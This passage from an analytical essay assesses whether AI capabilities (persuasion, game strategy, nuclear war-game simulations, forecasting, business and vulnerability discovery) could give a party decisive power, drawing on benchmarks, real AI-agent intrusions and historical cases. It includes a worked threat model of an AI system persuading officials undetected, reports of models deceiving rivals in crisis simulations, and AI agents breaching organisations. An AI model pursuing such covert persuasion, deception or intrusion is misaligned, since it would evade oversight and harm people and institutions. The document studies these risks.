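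A persuasion campaign run the week before a vote can still decide it, even if the effect fades within months. It would help much less in keeping power afterwards, when the winner needs continued support.

### Winning over an official

An AI system trying to get a minister to sign an order, or an engineer to hand over a password, would need to persuade only a few people. Getting their attention would be easier, because officials read messages and meet advisers as part of their work. But the experiments provide even less evidence about officials than about voters. Most of the volunteers didn't know the persuader and had little at stake, whereas an official may lose a career by agreeing and can ask colleagues, or another AI system, for advice.

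Knowing more about an issue offers some protection against AI persuasion. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Officials might still be vulnerable to false claims. Volunteers' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. A minister with a good staff could have the claims checked if there was time.

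An average effect is also the wrong measure for someone who needs only one success. Suppose an AI system had a 2 per cent chance of persuading each of 50 officials, any one of whom could give it what it needed. If the chances were independent, it would have a 64 per cent chance of persuading at least one. But if each attempt also had a 5 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance of approaching all 50 without raising it would be only about 8 per cent. The system could not safely practise on the officials, and volunteers who give away a few pence are poor substitutes for them.

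## Strategy in games, war games and forecasting

Someone who plans to win over officials one by one, or to attack a rival's computers first, has to guess how the other side will respond. Computers have been far better than people at this in board games for years. It is less clear whether AI can predict responses in wars, treaties or business, where nobody can practise on the real thing. Researchers therefore test AI with simulations, forecasting tournaments and imaginary companies.

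### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a champion chess program after training by *self-play*, which means practising against copies of itself. It began with random moves and knew only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also predicts the result with a number *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
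2. Before each move, the program explores 800 possible continuations, guided by the network, and tends to play the move it explored most. It does this for both sides.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The program adjusts the network to predict the result better and to choose moves more as the search did. The next games use the adjusted network.

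The error in a prediction is (*z* − *v*)², where *v* is the network's rating of a position and *z* is the game's result, with a win counted as 1. If the network rates a position at 0.2 and that side goes on to win, the error is 0.64. A rating of 0.9 would have given an error of 0.01. The network keeps improving because it learns from the moves found by the search, which looks further ahead and so usually finds better moves than the network does alone.

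AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised chips. A person who played one game a day would need 120,000 years to play that many. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Self-play also avoids the shortage of rewards that Barak and Edelman expected in long tasks, because the opponent is exactly as good as the player and even a beginner wins some games. AlphaZero learned chess even though a game can last a hundred moves and gives only one result at the end, so length alone does not make a plan unlearnable.

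But the method needs exact rules as well as the repeatable, automatically scored attempts on Karpathy's list. The program needs the rules to work out what each move leads to. The table compares chess with activities that matter more for power.

| Activity | Exact rules | Clear result | Millions of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business | No | Yes, in profits, but slowly | No |
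| War | No | Sometimes | No |
| Diplomacy between states | No | Seldom | No |

An army could train an AI by self-play in a simulated war, but the AI would learn strategies that win in the simulation, including ones that rely on its errors. If the programmers forgot that tanks run out of fuel, the AI would learn to plan advances that would strand its troops in a real war.

Skill at one game may also be useless in another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that the network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The same training method worked for both games, but only because both have exact rules and a clear winner.

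### Games in which players talk

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players each run a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in an anonymous online league. Meta reported that over 40 games Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Meta had trained it on messages from human games and combined this with a planner that predicted the other players' moves. Self-play alone could not have produced Cicero, because a program that has negotiated only with its own copies develops habits that people don't share. Cicero was a strong player, but the league did not test it against the world's best players.

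General language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each tested model played France against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, but between 6 and 14 per cent of orders were invalid. Beating six copies of a weak model is also weak evidence of how these models would do against experienced people.

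Letting players negotiate can even make a model play worse. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, which was good at planning moves, ended with much less territory when players could negotiate than when they couldn't. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well either way.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that certain negotiating tactics were associated with success in games between people, and that language models negotiated differently from people. Further training made the models negotiate more like people. This might not make them win more often, because good players may use those tactics but win for other reasons.

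These models are well behind today's, but people also beat language models in a more recent contest. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto. In this game, players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. The best division depends on what everyone else chooses, so players have to guess how the others think. The most successful people built up five strong positions and kept some troops in four weaker ones. The language models more often chose obvious number patterns, and did worse. A program that could practise against thousands of human entries would probably improve quickly, but a real opponent may provide only one entry to learn from.

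### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time. They announced an intention and then picked an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Some crises had a deadline, while others could run for up to 40 turns. The table leaves out three games that models played against copies of themselves.

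| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

The models were capable of deception. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which made it look reliable. Once it escalated further, most of its moves went beyond what it had announced. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its rivals learned they could ignore its threats. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won.

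All three models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

Much of this may reflect the simulator. Every game had a winner, even those that reached all-out nuclear war, where retaliation might in reality have destroyed both sides. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a random accident in the game made its attack larger than the one it chose. The briefing described one leader as unpredictable, so a model that played this leader erratically may only have been following instructions. And because nothing happens after the last turn, a last-minute nuclear strike has fewer consequences for the attacker than it would in reality.

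The simulator can't explain all of the differences between the models, however. Payne had seen similar differences between the companies' earlier models in the prisoner's dilemma, a much simpler game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Google's model played ruthlessly there too, and OpenAI's kept cooperating even when others exploited it.

Payne's crises had no human players, but he describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded. The study could not show whose choices were better, because there was no real war to test them against.

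Language models often escalate in war-game studies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models ran eight countries for 14 simulated days. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over a simulation.

A model can also give different answers to the same question about a crisis. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a country should do in 151 scenarios. They put each version of a question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when advising North Korea.

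A government that asked one of these models for advice might therefore have received a different answer if it had asked again a minute later. Unpredictability can help against an opponent, but it also means that one good recommendation from an adviser is weak evidence of skill. Even a perfectly consistent model would have been tested only on a short crisis, not on a plan that takes years.

### Scoring forecasts of real events

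Forecasting tournaments avoid the simulator's mistakes because they score forecasts against real events. The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance to a party's election victory, 30 per cent to a strike and 90 per cent to a treaty. The party wins the election, the strike doesn't happen, and the treaty fails.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
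|---|---|---|---|
| Election victory | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Strike | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Treaty | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.31 |

Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored better, at 0.25. The one confident mistake about the treaty outweighed two good forecasts. AlphaZero learned from the same kind of squared error, but it got 44 million results in nine hours, while a forecaster may wait months for one.

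Researchers can get results faster by testing AI on events that have already happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly better than the typical superforecaster on questions about such events, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. These results may be unreliable, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), because a search engine can return a page written after the event that gives away the answer. Live questions, whose answers nobody knows yet, don't have this problem.

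Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the most direct contest between AI and human forecasters on live questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions on subjects such as elections, company results and conflicts. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

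| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For yes-or-no questions, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the professionals gave 70 per cent to something that then happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 57 per cent, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it about 69.8 per cent.

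The professional team still led the bot team in summer, but the gap had nearly closed and the lead could easily be chance. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

Metaculus might need years to tell whether the bots have stopped at the professionals' level or slightly passed it, although it would notice a large lead much sooner. In spring the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 tournaments of the same size.

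### Competing with superforecasters and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, the same lead that a forecaster who always knew the true probability would have over one who was always 13 percentage points off. The institute expected AI to catch up in about November 2026. By July, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were already too close to the superforecasters to tell which was better.

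However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But the Metaculus contest supports part of its objection, because the human forecasts there were current and the bots still hadn't passed the professionals.

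Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market's price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters would have done better by copying the price they had seen. None clearly did better than the price, though the leading AI system and the superforecasters came close. This is a serious weakness for someone seeking an advantage over rivals, because the rivals can read the price too.

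Some companies say their AI beats the markets. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. That result may not be typical, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

AI's clearest advantage is the amount of work it can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A company he works with has a system that read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A government could use such a system to track thousands of questions that it has no staff to study, even if no single forecast were better than an expert's.

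Rivals could probably build similar forecasting systems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, hobbyists regularly finish in the top five of Metaculus's bot tournaments, and the time people spend building a bot has almost no correlation with its score. An open-source bot came 11th in spring. Good forecasting depends mostly on access to a leading model, so to get far ahead, a party would need a model that others didn't have.

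The best human forecasters also use AI for research, so the contest is partly between people with AI and AI alone. Barak and Edelman's comparison of a human chief executive with an AI one is similar. On their view, the forecasters should at least keep up, and so far they have. But the bots were far behind in 2025, so a draw in 2026 may mean that the bots are overtaking them.

The spring questions all had answers by May 2026, so the tournament measured forecasting over a few months. It also tested prediction rather than the ability to choose between plans. Nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened under a rejected plan, so a system could become the world's best forecaster without anyone having checked how well it chooses.

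### Running a business

Running a business requires decisions as well as predictions, and the bank balance measures the results. Most tests simulate the business so that a year of trading takes less than a year.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and keeping enough cash. Each model ran the business five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, but even leading models sometimes sold nothing. Averaged across its runs, every model eventually stopped making progress. The models often lost track of what they were doing, which is a problem with consistency more than with strategy.

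Later tests are harder. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the buyer. In *AutoVend* (2026), one AI system runs 20 sites from a shared warehouse and has to pay for every visit. A bad decision about stock can therefore cost money long after the system makes it, as it would in a real company.

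When a language model plays the suppliers, the results vary from run to run and raise the same doubts as the simulated people in persuasion research. Suppliers that follow fixed rules make the results repeatable, but unlike real suppliers, they don't change their behaviour when someone exploits them.

Tests with real customers are rarer. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold things below cost. That model is now far out of date, but the experiment shows why progress is slow to measure. A month of trading gave only one result, which could have depended on the particular products, office or customers.

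An AI system that ran a real company profitably for a year would refute the idea that AI can't stay on course for long. But it might succeed by checking sales every day and correcting small mistakes, which wouldn't resolve Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range choices such as entering a new market or joining an alliance. A faster simulation wouldn't resolve them either, because its designers would first have to know how such choices turn out.

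## What has happened in actual use

In tests, AI has become much better at breaking into software and changing people's minds, but anyone seeking power has to use these abilities against real opponents. For some of the five fields, there is little evidence of how AI performs in actual use. Outsiders can rarely tell which strategies came from an AI system. In mathematics, the clearest practical effect of AI so far is the hurried switch to new encryption. There are better records for cyber operations, programming and elections.

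### Flaws found and flaws used

A disclosed vulnerability normally gets a number in a public register called CVE. According to KIberblick's German article *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. Some of it occurred because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, according to the tracking website Zero Day Clock.

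A *known exploited vulnerability* is a flaw that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, puts on a public list once it has evidence that attackers have used it. Rosendahl (2026) reports in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, written for Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, that by the end of September disclosures of vulnerabilities were up 105 per cent on a year earlier, but additions to CISA's list were up only 37 per cent. Additions had risen 30 per cent the year before, when AI was much worse at finding flaws. If they had risen 30 per cent again, there would have been only about 5 per cent fewer of them.

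Microsoft's monthly security releases show the same gap between flaws disclosed and flaws attackers have used. They averaged about 100 advisories before June (Dontje 2026, *There's only so much code*). September's release had 975, and attackers had used three of those flaws. October's had 1,415, of which Microsoft rated 85 critical and attackers had used one (Hinton 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

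VulnCheck and Google each count exploited flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) summarises VulnCheck's figures, and Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the figures from Google's September analysis.

| Who counted | Period | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos, from CISA's list | January–September 2026, compared with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
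| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Google | January–August 2026 | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures imply that the number of exploited flaws per month rose by about two thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found growth of almost 100 per cent. The companies use different lists and compare different periods, which probably explains much of the disagreement, but all three counts show attackers using more flaws than before.

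All three companies sell security products. Google has a reason to make the threat look large, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) both describes a shift to autonomous attacks and advertises Google's AI defence service. VulnCheck can profit from the opposite message, because it sells information about which flaws attackers are using, and that information is worth more if customers can safely leave most other flaws until later.

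Each of these lists gives a flaw one entry, whether criminals use it against ten thousand companies or a spy uses it once.

### Repairs that lag behind

A newly found software flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and the owners of affected computers install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than writing or installing fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous eight weeks, the company had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

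The record probably understates how many flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix.

Checking reports also takes a lot of work. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they have to decide whether each report describes a real danger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. In a pilot project, GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking themselves and reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe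 in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

Organisations often fail to install fixes that are already available. Verizon found that they had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the known exploited vulnerabilities detected on their systems, and that repairs were taking longer than before (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Many companies take weeks or months to install an update (Alspach, 2026, *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*). Since June, CISA has given US federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

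Attackers can be faster than that. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026, and the average time from disclosure to attack was three days (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck found a much longer median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, but that too was down, from 120 days in 2025. Studies of recent flaws tend to find short delays because the flaws that take longer to exploit haven't been attacked yet.

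A case from February shows how a discovery by AI can help attackers before it helps everyone else. An autonomous research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week.

Owners who rush repairs can also break their own systems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws found with Mythos. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. Press reports linked the outages to the rush to install repairs, though the link is not certain in every case.

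Installing many repairs quickly could plausibly cause serious problems. If each repair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, a company that installs 100 in a month has about a 10 per cent chance of breaking something important, rising to about 76 per cent if it installs 1,415. Testing every repair first would reduce the risk but leave the flaws open for longer.

### Whether the flood has peaked

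Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its development, wrote in November that the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The release he was describing was large, but partly because he had been too busy to include some of the code a week earlier. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that the release contained many fixes made with AI, which he saw as progress in reducing the number of bugs.

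There is good reason to expect reports of mistakes found by AI to peak eventually. Dontje writes that AI is working through decades of old code and has so far found only familiar kinds of mistakes. Researchers discovered a new kind, the format string flaw, in 2000, and reports of it rose until 2005 and then declined. The amount of old code is limited, and developers can have AI check new code before they release it.

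It is less clear that the peak has come. Torvalds was writing about one project. Days earlier, Linux had finished its busiest period ever for accepting new code, with 19,671 changes, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Microsoft's October release was 45 per cent larger than September's. Better models may also find flaws in the same code that earlier ones missed. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, warned in mid-November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away and that there would not be enough time to repair critical infrastructure.

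### Why attacks have grown more slowly

One explanation is that few attackers had the best models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market, and AISI found that downloadable models were months behind the leading closed ones. Only 8 per cent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI playing an operational part, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets and goals. That low figure doesn't prove that attackers lacked good models, because victims can usually see that somebody got in but not whether an AI system wrote the exploit.

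If lack of access held attackers back, exploitation should rise sharply once such models spread. In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that the models would spread between November 2026 and May 2027, so this autumn's figures are too early to test the idea.

A related explanation is that defenders got the models first. Google, for instance, reported most of the flaws it fixed in a recent Chrome update. However, once flaws became public, attackers were about as likely to use those found with AI as any others. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent of all flaws. This is slightly surprising because, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google*, flaws found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's computer.

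Early access could still have prevented many attacks by helping makers repair flaws before any attacker found them, but prevented attacks would not appear in any list. A better test would compare products whose makers had early access with similar products whose makers did not.

The lists are also late. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) measured the time between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,732 flaws on CISA's list.

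| Time from publication to confirmed exploitation | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication or earlier | 13% |
| 1 to 30 days | 19% |
| 31 days to a year | 23% |
| More than a year | 45% |

If the flaws that Microsoft disclosed in October follow this pattern, only about a third of those that eventually reach CISA's list will be on it a month after disclosure. The true delay is probably shorter, because CISA started the list in 2021 and added many older flaws then. One way to avoid the delay is to count only flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication. VulnCheck found about 200 of these in the first half of 2026, barely more than the 194 it gives for 2025 and the 196 for 2024. But Mythos Preview appeared only in April, so most of that half-year came before its release or very soon after.

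CISA can also miss attacks. In November attackers began using new flaws in OpenEMR, which an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to keep patient records. VulnCheck was running decoy copies of the program and recorded the first attacks a day after the disclosure. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that by 4 December VulnCheck had seen attackers use eight flaws, none of which was on CISA's list.

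The explanation with the most direct support is that finding new flaws was never what held most attackers back. Criminals can use one good flaw against many victims, and old flaws remain open for years. A third of the flaws CISA added to its list in 2026 date from 2025 or earlier. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Greig quotes Google's researchers as attributing the rise in exploitation to fast use of high-risk flaws, not to a large number of zero-days. So attackers may be gaining more from using AI to read published patches than from using it to find new flaws.

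This explanation fits a criminal who will attack any victim. It is a much worse fit for a government that needs to get into one particular command network whose owners install every security patch promptly. Known flaws won't work there, so the government has to find one that nobody else knows about, and AI has made that search cheaper.

### What a sole holder could do

These counts don't show what would happen if only one party had such a model. In 2026 several companies had good models. They told software makers what they found, and other researchers published thousands of flaws for anyone to read, whereas a sole holder who wanted power would tell nobody.

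The catalogues that Zero Day Clock follows added about 84 exploited flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026. Suppose a state collected a thousand secret flaws and used 20 of them in one night against a rival's electricity, telephone and military networks. The stockpile would not appear in the figures before the attack, and even if the victims identified all 20 flaws, the month would look only slightly busier than average.

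Severity ratings might not give much warning either. Security experts told Alspach that AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, while defenders often fix only the highest-scoring ones. The small number of exploited flaws is therefore weak evidence that a sole holder would fail. Nor is it evidence that one would succeed, since nobody has tried a campaign of this kind against a rival that could reconnect its networks and strike back.

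### Three intrusions

In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The three months between the intrusion and the warning matter most here, because a hostile intruder could have done a lot in that time.

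Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to attack Anthropic. By their account, the agents got into the company's business systems through another firm's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported in October that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents had not reached its source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for outside testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

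The Cathedral case suggests that owning some of the best cyber models doesn't make a company safe, because it still depends on software that others write and run, and it can't fix all of that itself. This makes a lead in AI harder to keep, since a thief who copied the weights would have the same model. But the agents did not get the weights, which companies guard more closely than salary records, so the case doesn't show that AI can take an organisation's best-protected assets in a day.

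In a third case, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in took hours instead of the weeks a person would probably have needed, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance magazine. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards because it expected the agents to stay inside an isolated test environment. All three cases involved real organisations rather than simulated networks. But they are all successes that people chose to publish or had to disclose, so we can't tell from them how often such attempts fail.

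### Programmers' output

Programming shows a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The bottleneck formula can roughly explain why releases rose less than coding. Coding became 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180 per cent, while releases became 1.3 times as frequent, a rise of 30 per cent. The formula gives this result if writing code was originally about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and the other 64 per cent did not speed up. That other work would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fitting it into existing systems. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56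 per cent.

The calculation assumes that useful code grows in proportion to coding activity. Some of the extra code may instead have gone into projects that nobody finished, or into longer programs that do the same job. Releases may also have become larger, and if so, counting them understates the gain.

Downloads may have lagged because people didn't have more time to try the additional releases. A company selling software has to overcome this problem, but a government writing programs for its own army does not. The government would still have to test its programs, and the outages in November suggest that installing new code in a hurry can cause failures.

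A company using AI to improve its own AI can skip many of these steps. It doesn't need customers for an experimental training program, and a failed run wastes only compute. The small rise in releases is therefore weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion than against a sudden transformation of the whole economy.

### The 2026 elections

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, 21 per cent of adults said in an AP-NORC survey, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), that they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. This is a far larger share than the 0.9 per cent who accepted Chen, Kalla and colleagues' paid invitation to talk to a chatbot. Those people were responding to an advertisement, while the 21 per cent had questions of their own.

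The survey does not show that AI changed any votes. People who asked what a ballot measure would do may have received a neutral answer or already decided how to vote, and some who planned to ask may never have done so.

As a rough upper estimate, support for one side would rise by about one percentage point if all 21 per cent voted, every chatbot argued for that side, and each conversation had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points that Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed. If one company controlled half of the conversations and the other chatbots stayed neutral, the rise would be about half a point. A rise of either size would not overcome a clear majority, but it could decide a close race for a seat in Congress, and control of a chamber sometimes depends on a few such races.

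Measuring how chatbots affect real votes is much harder than measuring persuasion in an experiment. Ballots are secret, and people who consult a chatbot may differ from other voters in age, education and interest in politics, so a difference in how the two groups vote would prove little. A company could settle the question by giving randomly chosen users slightly different answers and later asking them how they voted. But doing so would interfere in the election, and if the company did it in secret, nobody else would know the result.

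## Historical cases and scenarios of decisive advantage

A company that secretly tipped an election would have helped choose a government, but it would not command the army or own the power stations. Someone far ahead in mathematics, software, hacking, persuasion or strategy could turn that lead into power over rivals in three ways. A lead in one field might be enough, for example if hackers could switch off all their rivals' weapons. Leads in several fields might work together, for example if a strategist used stolen messages to find the weakest alliance and persuasive AI to help split it. Or whoever is ahead could use these skills to gain control of money, workers, weapons and laboratories that other people already have.

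Britain's East India Company gained Bengal by getting control of resources that others already had. At Plassey in 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. He had secretly promised the throne to one of the opposing generals, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside. Eight years later the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. Clive needed muskets and people to fire them, but no new instrument. A decisive advantage without new instruments could likewise involve a great deal of force, as long as that force already exists and whoever seeks the advantage can get control of it.

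### Codebreaking in the Second World War

The Allies had a large and secret lead in codebreaking for much of the war. In 1932, Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring of Enigma, the German army's cipher machine, with help from documents that a German official sold to French intelligence. They shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park extended these methods and eventually had about 200 electromechanical machines searching for each day's settings. The Germans kept trusting Enigma until they surrendered.

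Mathematics alone was not always enough to break Enigma. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and for about ten months Bletchley Park could read very few of their messages. It could read them again after British sailors, two of whom drowned, boarded a sinking submarine, U-559, and took its codebooks.

Knowing the enemy's plans did not win battles by itself. Before the German airborne invasion of Crete in May 1941, the Allied commander had a good summary of the plan from decoded messages, but he still lost the island in less than two weeks. A year later, American codebreakers worked out that the Japanese navy was heading for Midway. The Americans sank four Japanese aircraft carriers there, but they needed their own carriers and dive-bombers to do it.

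Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the Second World War by at least two years and probably by four. The atomic bomb was ready by the summer of 1945, which is a reason to doubt the higher figure. Even on Hinsley's estimate, the codebreakers hastened a victory that also depended on Allied factories, ships and armies. Poland had the best Enigma codebreakers in 1939, but Germany and the Soviet Union still conquered it in five weeks, although changes to the machine had recently kept the Poles from reading most messages.

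### Attacks through computers

Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. The plant's control system had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the program in. According to press reports, the attackers had first tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

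NotPetya did far more damage but achieved less for its makers. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread around the world, destroying data. The American government put the cost at $10 billion, or about one eight-thousandth of the world's annual output. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, and Ukraine did not give in to Russia.

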